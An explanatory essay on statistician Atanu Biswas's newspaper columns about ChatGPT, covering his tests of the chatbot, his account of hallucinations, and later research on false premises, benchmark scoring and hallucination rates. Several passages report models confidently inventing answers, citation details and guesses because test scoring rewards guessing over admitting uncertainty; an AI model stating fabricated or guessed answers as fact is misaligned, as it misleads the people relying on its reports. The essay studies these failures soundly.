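# Atanu Biswas's newspaper columns on ChatGPT and generative AI

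## Who Atanu Biswas is and what he has written about generative AI

Atanu Biswas is a professor of statistics at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata. Since January 2023 he has written for Indian newspapers about ChatGPT and other generative AI, which is software that trains on existing examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. He bases some of his claims about these systems on his own conversations with ChatGPT, some on a statistician's account of how such programs work, and the rest on cases and forecasts that other people reported.

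*Prof Atanu Biswas*, his entry in Vidwan, an Indian directory of researchers, lists him as a professor in the institute's Applied Statistics Unit since 1998, with 165 articles. Several of these concern the design of clinical trials, including "response-adaptive" designs, in which earlier patients' results change the next patient's odds of getting each treatment. Another applies an autoregressive process, which predicts each number in a series from the numbers before it, to Covid-19 data. "Autoregressive" is also the technical word for how ChatGPT writes. Biswas used it in the opening paragraph of his first column on the chatbot and, unlike most newspaper columnists, knew the term from his own field.

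He had also been writing newspaper columns for years by then. *Atanu Biswas*, the index of his columns in the financial daily Business Standard, goes back at least to September 2018, when he wrote "Big data, bigger aspiration, little expertise", on the obsession with big data in industry, sport, health care and policymaking. A year later he wrote about errors in medical diagnosis, starting from the two kinds of error possible in any statistical test (a false alarm and a miss). In May 2020 he called for a cheaper sampling scheme to estimate how many people had Covid-19, and in April 2021 he wrote about exit polls. He has also written about coffee shops and bank PINs. The index carries the biography of a neurologist of the same name, but the bylines on the columns identify the statistician.

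### What ChatGPT was, and what the GPT models are

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with an account could type a question or request in ordinary language on a web page and get a written answer within seconds, free of charge. The program used earlier parts of the conversation, so a user could follow up or point out a mistake. Biswas (2023), in *ChatGPT vs humans*, reported that it had a million users in its first five days and that Microsoft was in talks to invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI. The computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee considered it the closest AI had come to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse with a person without being recognised as a machine. Banerjee (2023), in *The conundrum of ChatGPT*, left open whether such a machine reasons.

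People used fiction to make sense of generative AI. The editorial *A Braver New World?* (2023) discussed *R. U. R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". Biswas wrote about "Compu", a 1978 story by the Bengali film-maker Satyajit Ray, in which a computer brain that can answer questions eventually rebels.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on text to assign probabilities to what comes next. It writes by choosing one token after another, each a word or part of a word. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare one splits into several. In the systems of that period, a single Bengali word could take ten tokens or more.

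To answer a question, the program first cuts it into tokens. It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in the case of GPT-3, and these probabilities add up to one. It picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, attaches it to the end of the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next place. If the tokens of a text are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the model's probability for the whole text is

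P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Every factor depends on the tokens before it. That is all "autoregressive" means here, and it is the same idea as in the Covid series, with words in place of case counts.

The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which are set using text and other material called the training data. During training, the program predicts the next token of a real passage, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the numbers are fixed. The 2022 version of ChatGPT answered using only these numbers and the conversation so far, without looking anything up.

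A model has a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Biswas encountered this in his Statesman column *A chat with ChatGTP* (the misspelling is the newspaper's). ChatGPT's answers gave 2021 as the cutoff and still named Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister, although two successors had taken office by the end of 2022. That answer had once been correct, unlike a hallucination, which is a fluent and confident statement that is false or invented.

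GPT stands for Generative Pre-trained Transformer, a transformer being a type of neural network. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, or internal numbers. GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it and had no special training in conversation. GPT-3.5 was a series of improved versions, and ChatGPT was a refined version of one of them, as Biswas correctly told his readers. OpenAI refined it largely by having people write example conversations and rank alternative answers, then training the program towards the sort of answer they ranked highly.

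GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It accepted images as well as text, and paying users could select it inside ChatGPT. It did much better than ChatGPT on at least one university exam. Kernel's *AI Assistant or Ace Student?* (2023) describes how Arindam Khan, who teaches computer science at the Indian Institute of Science, gave both systems the six questions he had set for his course on randomised algorithms. ChatGPT got two right, while GPT-4 beat his students' median score.

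"ChatGPT" is therefore the name of a product, and OpenAI has repeatedly changed the model inside it. The ChatGPT answers that Biswas reports from the first weeks came from GPT-3.5. Some of his favourite examples come from other people's experiments in 2020 with an older model, GPT-3. He usually says so, but he often draws conclusions about AI in general.

### The columns

Biswas was probably writing about these systems before ChatGPT existed. Business Standard ran a column on GPT-3, apparently in December 2021, by a professor of statistics at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata. The excerpt that identifies the author's post does not include his name, but the style is fairly good evidence that he was Biswas. The column ends with "shades of grave uncertainties". Biswas ended his January 2023 column with "a shadow of uncertainty", and the summary line of his April 2024 column on AI and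 books includes "a shade of uncertainty".

Business Standard dates its columns by their last update. The other papers' columns have to be dated from their contents. In *ChatGPT vs humans*, Biswas wondered whether OpenAI had fixed GPT-3's habit of answering absurd questions as if they were serious. He tested this in his Statesman column, which suggests that it came second, though probably not by much, since he still called the chatbot new. Two more columns date from the months after GPT-4's release. In *How generative AI is beset by hallucinations*, written for The Tribune, Biswas treated GPT-4 as already out and described a March 2023 article by the linguist Noam Chomsky and his co-authors as recent. Deccan Herald's *AI neither artificial nor intelligent* draws on the same article and also mentions GPT-4.

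These four columns share much of their material, so they are not four separate sets of observations. Three include an absurd question about rainbows, and two include a list of "living" Bengali novelists, two of whom are long dead. All four contain nearly the same sentence about AI's lack of common sense, by which Biswas means a practical understanding of how the physical and social world works.

After 2023 Biswas mostly stopped putting questions to the chatbot and wrote about how the technology was affecting other people. The only later column available in full is The Tribune's *DeepSeek’s rise spurs debate on data ethics*. He wrote it the week after DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese rival to ChatGPT, had wiped about $1 trillion off the value of shares, so it dates from early February 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training its model on the outputs of OpenAI's, a technique called distillation.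 Biswas called this a copycat technique and "not precisely stealing", and he discussed OpenAI's complaint alongside the lawsuits that newspapers, novelists and Indian publishers had brought against OpenAI for training on their work without permission. He hoped the dispute would lead to international rules on how AI companies use data.

It is a fair account of the dispute, with one slip. He cites a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues for the claim that distillation improves large language models, but those models did not exist yet, and the paper's experiments were on images and speech. He is still right that distillation was an ordinary technique long before DeepSeek.

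Biswas had long written about data for The Tribune. The Tribune's *Atanu Biswas* lists ten columns, and the six that are not about AI deal with data or polling. One of them argues for taxing data collection. In 2025, as India prepared for its AI summit the following year, he turned to whether a country can control its own AI technologies in The Tribune's *AI sovereignty*. The Tribune's *Art, books and awards*, on AI and literary prizes, dates from no later than 2 December 2025. Both columns are available only to subscribers.

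The later Business Standard columns are harder to use as evidence of what Biswas thinks. For most of them, only a headline and a summary line are available, and newspaper editors usually write the headline and often the summary. These are good evidence of a column's subject but weaker evidence of its argument. For the column on Ray's AI stories, the closing paragraph is also available, and in it Biswas credits Ray with anticipating present worries about AI. The Business Standard byline is again the statistician's.

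| Date | Newspaper | Column | Subject | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2023 | Business Standard | *ChatGPT vs humans* | What the new chatbot can and cannot do | Full text |
| Probably early 2023 | The Statesman | *A chat with ChatGTP* | His first session with it | Full text |
| Probably spring 2023 | The Tribune | *How generative AI is beset by hallucinations* | Why chatbots produce falsehoods | Full text |
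| 2023, after GPT-4 | Deccan Herald | *AI neither artificial nor intelligent* | Whether AI deserves its name | Full text |
| 13 November 2023 | Business Standard | *AI and the global job market* | Employment | Headline and summary line |
| 26 April 2024 | Business Standard | *AI edition of books* | AI and books | Headline and summary line |
| Early February 2025 | The Tribune | *DeepSeek’s rise spurs debate on data ethics* | Distillation and data ownership | Full text |
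| 2 May 2025 | Business Standard | *Satyajit Ray's timeless AI conundrum* | AI in Ray's fiction | Summary line and closing paragraph |
| 2025, by 26 November | The Tribune | *AI sovereignty* | National control of AI | Summary line and opening paragraph |
| 2025, by 2 December | The Tribune | *Art, books and awards* | AI and literary prizes | Summary line and opening paragraph |
| 2 January 2026 | Business Standard | *TV at 100* | Television's past and its AI-driven future | Headline and summary line |
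| 27 March 2026 | Business Standard | *The sound of (AI) music* | AI music and artists' incomes | Headline and summary line |
| 1 May 2026 | Business Standard | *Will AI kill us with love?* | Loneliness and chatbots | Headline and summary line |

The table is a minimum. Business Standard indexes his columns twenty to a page, and based on that count there could be about four more between mid-January and late September 2023, when newspapers were covering ChatGPT heavily. None of the thirteen headlines is about education or academic writing, which is a little surprising from a professor. Of the twenty columns that Business Standard lists from April 2024 to October 2026, five are about AI. Since May 2026 he has also written there about America's 250th anniversary, Tintin and Asterix, world maps and Hemingway's Pamplona.

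## His questions to ChatGPT and his verdict on its common sense

Biswas began his first session with ChatGPT by checking for a known fault. In 2020, GPT-3 had answered "two" when someone asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Biswas asked ChatGPT a similar question, "How many lightnings does it take to jump from Dhaka to ..." According to his column in The Statesman, ChatGPT replied that this was impossible, because lightning is an electrical discharge and not a means of transport. He thought the reply smarter than GPT-3's but criticized it for not mentioning that 19 isn't a place. That criticism is strict, since ChatGPT, unlike GPT-3, had rejected the question and given a true reason, though not the best one.

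He then asked whether Satyajit Ray or Albert Einstein was the better player. ChatGPT declined to rank them because both had made immense contributions to their fields, and Biswas objected that neither was a player. The question is less of a trick than he supposed, because Einstein was a keen violinist and Ray composed music for his films, so a person might reasonably take "player" to mean musician. But the reply Biswas quotes does not address playing of any kind, and it would have suited almost any question about two famous people.

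In his best test, Biswas asked ChatGPT who would win the US presidential election of 2024. It answered that nobody could predict this accurately and added that people should respect the outcome. Biswas approved. He then changed the year to 2025, when there was no election, and got virtually the same answer. ChatGPT had not taken into account whether the election existed.

ChatGPT also said it could write a Bengali poem in the style of Rabindranath Tagore. Biswas called the result rubbish but printed none of it. Its list of the best-known living statisticians included Sir David Cox, who had died in January 2022. Its list of the best-known living Bengali novelists consisted of Sirshendu Mukhopadhyay, Samaresh Majumdar, Sunil Gangopadhyay and Subodh Ghosh, but Gangopadhyay had died in 2012 and Ghosh in 1980.

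ChatGPT answered some questions well. It correctly described Professor Shonku, the scientist in Ray's stories, and Compu, his computer brain, and Biswas conceded that the training data "really covered a lot". In the story, Compu starts refusing to answer simple questions, so Biswas asked whether ChatGPT could do the same. It answered that it would keep responding for as long as it was working. This was a bit misleading, because ChatGPT does refuse some requests. In his January column for Business Standard, Biswas had described it refusing to give advice on stealing a car and recommending public transport instead.

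The last question came from his daughter, a college student, who asked what would happen if Severus Snape and Sirius Black, enemies in the Harry Potter novels, became friends. ChatGPT replied that this would depend on the author and that they did not become friends in the books. This was accurate but did not address the hypothetical. She concluded that such programs would never approach human imagination. However, ChatGPT did respond to an impossible premise in one of the January examples. When asked about Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015, it described how the changes since 1492 would have surprised him.

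### What the training cutoff explains

When Biswas pointed out that Cox was dead, ChatGPT replied that its training data stopped in 2021. This was a fair excuse, since Cox was still alive then. The answer had gone out of date, like the one about Boris Johnson.

ChatGPT gave the same excuse for its answer about the novelists, but it doesn't hold, because by 2021 Ghosh had been dead for about forty years and Gangopadhyay for nine. The answers about Johnson and Cox would have been right on the day the training data ended, whereas the one about Ghosh and Gangopadhyay was already false. Another of the January examples, the lyrics CNBC got when it asked for "The Ballad of Dwight Fry", was invented, so a later cutoff would not have fixed it either.

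The cutoff also doesn't explain ChatGPT's mistake about the 2025 election. The United States elects presidents every four years, and any large collection of English text from before 2021 would make that clear. ChatGPT had accepted a false assumption in the question. Its bad Bengali had nothing to do with dates either. The more likely cause is that the program had learned from little Bengali text, and perhaps also that it needed many tokens for each Bengali word.

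Biswas rightly rejected ChatGPT's excuse about the novelists, which is the sharpest moment in the column. But he was wrong to infer that the training data must contain errors about them, because a language model can produce a false sentence from accurate text. ChatGPT apologised and agreed as soon as he corrected it, but he never tried a false correction, such as telling it that Mukhopadhyay, who was alive, had died. It is therefore unclear whether the apology drew on information about the two dead men or was just the usual response to a complaint.

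Stale answers and weak Bengali have become much smaller problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the model was only a few months out of date at release. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Bengali. The score in any one language could be lower than the average, though not disastrously so. MILU also tests comprehension rather than writing, so a model could do well on it and still imitate Tagore badly.

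### Lacker's rainbows

Biswas relied heavily on the rainbow question, which comes from Kevin Lacker, an American software engineer and entrepreneur. In the January column he cited it alongside the journalist Matthew Hutson, who had written in Nature in March 2021 that AI could write like a human but lacked common sense about the physical and social world. Both the question and Hutson's article predate ChatGPT.

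Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, was more impressed by GPT-3 than Biswas's use of his work suggests. GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that dogs get into bad moods when they are hungry. It got four out of five weight comparisons right, missing only the one between a toaster and a pencil. Lacker wrote that ten years earlier he would have thought he was talking to a human. He then tried questions that no normal person would ask. GPT-3 answered that his foot had two eyes, that the sun had one and that there were three bonks in a quoit. It named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could converse normally but was not quite able to object that a question was nonsense.

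Lacker had started each session with the same prompt, or opening text, which contained five sensible questions, each with a straight answer. The obvious way for GPT-3 to continue was with another straight answer. He also warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically, and linked to experiments by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI and the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had got GPT-3 to express uncertainty.

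Cammarata's fix was to begin the prompt with a note that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, followed by two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger trial of the idea, with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing one about the volume of a square. It also wrongly flagged 7 of 36 sensible questions. In the terms of Biswas's old column on medical diagnosis, that is a miss rate of 7% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. Most of the false alarms came from questions that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

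This is decent evidence that GPT-3 could often tell sense from nonsense, and that Lacker's prompt did not elicit this ability. It is not evidence of much common sense, because in the same trial GPT-3 answered that a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars. It also treated the sensible question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows as a nonsense question, because the prompt used the rainbow question as an example of one.

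Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) used a prompt that allowed it to answer, admit ignorance or reply "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 gave the nonsense reply when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, an odd question with a clear answer (no, there are nine muses and eight planets). It gave the admission of ignorance when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of a driver's license. Davis reported every question he had tried with that prompt, and judged GPT-3 better than chance but "certainly not reliable". That judgment seems about right, and it differs greatly from both the rainbow anecdote and the enthusiasts' reply to it.

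### How much a dozen questions can show

Biswas asked about a dozen questions, which he chose himself, and reported one answer to each, a method he would presumably reject in a student's study. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so asking the Snape question again might have produced a story.

Three of the questions had a false or absurd premise: the lightning, the players and the 2025 election. By his marking, ChatGPT clearly failed two of them. The three were not a random sample of such questions, but even if they had been, the usual exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%, which is too wide to show whether ChatGPT falls for such questions rarely or nearly always.

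One list with two dead men on it is enough to show that ChatGPT could state falsehoods fluently, and anyone who meant to rely on it in early 2023 needed to know that. The paired election questions are also well designed, since they differ only in their premise. But these cases are weaker evidence for a verdict on common sense in general, and especially for a contrast with people. Biswas wrote that the mistakes made him more confident "in my abilities as a human", but he didn't put the questions to any other people. He knew in advance that there was no election in 2025, and someone hurrying through a string of quiz questions might not stop to check the premise.

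### Whether AI will "always" have this weakness

In January 2023, Biswas had allowed that OpenAI might have fixed such bugs, but he dropped that caveat when he wrote for Deccan Herald later that year. He retold the rainbow story, shortened GPT-3's reply to "Two", and concluded that AI still lacked common sense. He predicted that "Whatever its level of development, AI will always have this kind of weakness", and added that human intelligence would beat AI by ten goals in this respect. He did not mention that ChatGPT had already rejected his own version of the question.

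The forecast could mean that AI will always make some silly mistakes, or that it will always be far worse than people at avoiding them. The ten goals suggest he meant the second, stronger claim.

A team at Google has since tested something close to it. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four similar versions. They kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and put each one to 18 models six times. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

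The team's stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each, sixteen answers in all. If c of the six answers to one version are right, the chance that four picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways of choosing four things from n. Five right out of six therefore scores only 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the score for the family. On this measure the top five averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Had its errors fallen at random, its 97.8% on single tries would have meant only about 70% over sixteen answers. It did better than that because it mostly failed the same few questions every time.

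This study also has the human comparison that Biswas lacked. Four people attempted the original version of each question without tools and answered correctly 90.8% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, since the team had picked questions to trip up models and dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people could answer. The best models still scored higher, at least on a single try. The team did not measure how consistent the people were. People also fall for false premises. While the test was being prepared, three of four raters named a real treaty in response to a question about an event that had never happened.

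Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects in a picture, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. The errors closest to Biswas's complaint are the 8% in which a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed, much as ChatGPT did with the 2025 election. But only 12 of the 544 questions specifically test whether a model notices that something did not happen or does not exist, and 16 test everyday physical sense. Tests made up entirely of flawed questions are more informative about the weakness he described.

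The results of those tests vary widely. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle simple false-premise questions, so it uses harder ones in which the error emerges only after several steps of reasoning. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, which Arena published in 2026, asks 100 nonsense questions that use real terminology from law, medicine, finance, software and physics. Three models grade the replies, and at least two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among those tested. GPT-4o-mini clearly rejected 2% of the questions, the lowest share, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%, the highest. The best models from OpenAI and Google each rejected 48%. Models often did worse when given more time to reason, possibly because they spent it building an answer. These traps are much subtler than lightning from Dhaka, and a layman would miss many of them, but accepting half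 of them is still a real problem for a model.

Small models can also do badly on plainer questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device and found that it invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. Llama, a comparable model, did so about 13% of the time.

So the weakness was still there in 2026, and severe in some products. But the evidence counts against the words "whatever its level of development". On Gostev's questions, Anthropic's models went from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose and then slipped back. Arena takes the size of the gaps between companies as a sign that developers can train for this skill, which seems the natural reading, since a fixed defect of the technology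 would not vary so much between companies.

In the same Deccan Herald column, Biswas quoted a better forecast. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old in perception and movement. His point about perception describes the 2026 results well. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models did the reverse. Raising one Google model's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 percentage points to its consistency score on the mathematical questions and 3 points on the visual ones.

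## His statistical explanation of how chatbots answer and why they err

Biswas set out his own theory of these mistakes in the Tribune column on hallucinations. He wrote that generative AI does "statistical pattern matching" on an enormous body of training data. When someone asks a question, it searches its database, gives each possible answer a probability and may then reply with the most likely one. It cannot search everything, so some searches go badly and it hallucinates. He compared the task to catching a goldfish in the middle of the ocean with a small fishing net. As a remedy, he proposed much more research on the pattern-matching algorithm.

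He was right about the probabilities. He was wrong about the database, and both his diagnosis and his remedy depend on it.

### The capital of California

He used the question "What is the capital of California?" as an example and made up probabilities for its answers: Sacramento 82.3%, California 2.4%, Los Angeles 1.9%, San Diego 1.2%, Berkeley 0.17%, "and so on". These five leave about 12% for all other answers.

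A program that always picks the likeliest answer will reply "Sacramento" every time. ChatGPT usually samples instead, drawing an answer at random according to the given probabilities. If the five named answers were the only ones, Sacramento's share would be 82.3/87.97, or 93.6%, and about one reply in sixteen would name the wrong place.

Developers can adjust the lottery with a setting called temperature, written T. If pᵢ is the original probability of answer i, its new probability is

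pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate answers. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Sacramento rises to 99.8%, and only about one reply in 600 is wrong. At T = 2 the formula takes square roots, and Sacramento falls to 67%. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into always taking the top answer.

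A low temperature helps only when the right answer already has the highest probability. If the program gave Los Angeles the highest probability, lowering T would make it reply "Los Angeles" more often. Changing the temperature also doesn't help with a birthday that the training data never mention. If all 365 dates are equally probable, they remain so at every T, and the program's pick will almost certainly be wrong.

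Biswas simplified in one harmless way, by giving probabilities to whole answers instead of tokens.

### Why there was no search to go wrong

The version of ChatGPT that Biswas used generated answers from numbers fixed during training and had no database. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, also distinguishes predicting plausible continuations of text from retrieving verified facts.

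Biswas's opening example should have made him suspicious. He asked ChatGPT what Aristotle would have said if he had met Tagore, and it produced a compliment about Tagore's grasp of teleology, which Biswas called awesome. The two men lived more than two thousand years apart, so there was no record of a meeting.

He also named the wrong technology, telling readers that this kind of AI typically uses generative adversarial networks or variational autoencoders. In the first, one neural network produces fakes while another tries to tell them from real examples. The second compresses examples into a short code and learns to rebuild them from it. Both are best known for making images. ChatGPT is a transformer, and Biswas had called it an "autoregressive language model" in January. Perhaps he was thinking of image generators, since the Tribune column also mentions Dall-E, but the mistakes he was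 trying to explain were all in text.

Mistaking a chatbot for a database is the more damaging error. A failed database search returns nothing, which amounts to "I don't know". A language model assigns a probability to every token whatever the question, so it can always produce a next word, and it produces false answers in the same way as true ones. Biswas was puzzled that Bard, with Google's search engine behind it, could get a simple fact wrong. This is much less puzzling if Bard was composing an answer rather than looking one up.

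Biswas comes closer to the truth in one rather garbled sentence of the column, which says that a hallucinating program "will not try to be right" and will just complete the text. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech similarly says in *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, published in Communications of the ACM, that models have an incentive to produce plausible text, whether or not it is factual.

### Facts that appear only once

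Biswas also blamed errors in the training data, which do cause some hallucinations. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues' proof starts from an easier task than writing. The model has to sort true statements from false ones in a set where half are true statements from the training data and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do this if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. They showed that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, so a model that can't sort the statements reliably will also make errors when it writes.

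Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, illustrates this with photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to identify a pet's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues estimated how often such errors occur using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If someone catches a thousand butterflies and 200 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that people ask about will be missing from the data. If the model gives a date anyway, it will nearly always be wrong.

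The exact result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, which leaves about 19% minus δ. The result holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified world where the right answers are random and unrelated to one another.

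A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Training a model to predict the next token pushes it towards calibration, so δ is small and the model makes errors. But developers can use further training to teach the model to say that it does not know, which makes δ large and allows the error rate to fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their example of a system that never hallucinates answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Biswas blamed ChatGPT's errors on a database, but answering only from a real database would have prevented them.

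The capital of California is a poor example of a question that chatbots tend to get wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work published in Nature, notes that models rarely err on the capitals of countries because the training data repeat them so often. The same should be true of Sacramento.

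One-off facts don't explain every error either. Models have often invented references to books and papers, even though these usually get many mentions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The dead novelists on ChatGPT's list are probably another such error, since the writers were well known and their deaths were not obscure.

For errors like these, Biswas's remedy makes some sense. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. That was an improvement in the algorithm, much as he had hoped. But no algorithm can work out a stranger's birthday from data that don't contain it, so the program has to look it up or answer "I don't know."

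### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model therefore scores better by guessing, even at a birthday, where its chance of being right is one in 365. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten popular tests might give any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they end up favouring the version that guesses.

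OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

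Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question itself what a mistake will cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). A model that has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if the expected score is more than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt on each side cancels, leaving p > t. With a penalty of 1 point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

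Indian students know this kind of marking well, and Kalai and colleagues cite three Indian entrance exams as precedents. But the penalties in those exams are much milder than a language model would need. NEET, for medical colleges, gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so t is only 20%, and a blind guess among four options still gains marks on average. GATE, for postgraduate engineering, deducts a third of a mark for a wrong answer to a one-mark multiple-choice question, so t is 25%, and a blind guess breaks even on average.

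In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested how the marking affects a simple precaution. Each of four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. When the questions stated the marking scheme, the precaution raised every model's score at every penalty. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

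Sebastian Farquhar, who developed a related method at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that this kind of precaution does not catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

The work on marking is convincing about the incentive but less so as an excuse, because developers don't have to select for accuracy alone, and some have evidently stopped. Most of its authors also worked for a company that builds these models.

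### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of hard factual questions that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54 out of 100. When the first version launched eleven months earlier, the top score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

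Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, which means that when it lacks the right answer, it almost always declines to answer. It does not mean that Argon gets 4% of all questions wrong.

The difference matters when comparing models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% of the questions wrong, or about two thirds of those it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and its net score implies that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Claude answers more questions correctly, which might suit a student, but the answers Gemini gives are more likely to be right, which might matter more to a pharmacist.

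Error rates are much higher in long conversations about specialised subjects. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, put 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming to several models and had another model ask follow-up questions. The researchers required the tested models to cite sources for factual claims, then checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, failed on about 60% of claims without web search and about 30% with it.

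Opus 4.5 is no longer a current model. A true claim can also fail this test if the cited source doesn't support it, and the automatic judge disagreed with human checkers on about 12% of its content decisions. Even so, 30% is high for a system that could look things up. Models often cited a real paper but invented details about it. By contrast, Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had already reached about 1% on a test of well-documented topics, without any search. A hallucination rate therefore means very little without the questions used to measure it.

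### Correlation and explanation

Biswas also took a broader claim from Noam Chomsky and his co-authors, who called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". They wrote that the human mind looks for explanations, not "brute correlations among data points". On this view, a chatbot that made fewer errors would still be a statistical pattern matcher.

The distinction between prediction and explanation matters in statistics. Someone who knows only that a falling barometer predicts a storm can forecast fairly well, but someone who knows the explanation also knows that pushing the needle down will not bring rain. Researchers run randomised clinical trials, Biswas's own specialty, largely because correlations in patients' records cannot show what a drug does. He could have made this argument better than most columnists, but he mostly relied on quotations to make it.

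A program trained on correlations is not necessarily limited to reproducing them. Its training data include textbooks, arguments and the results of those trials, and predicting the next line of an argument may require some grasp of how the argument works. Kalai and colleagues add that, statistically, producing text one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. The fact that a program predicts words therefore does not show that it cannot explain, though whether it can remains an open question.

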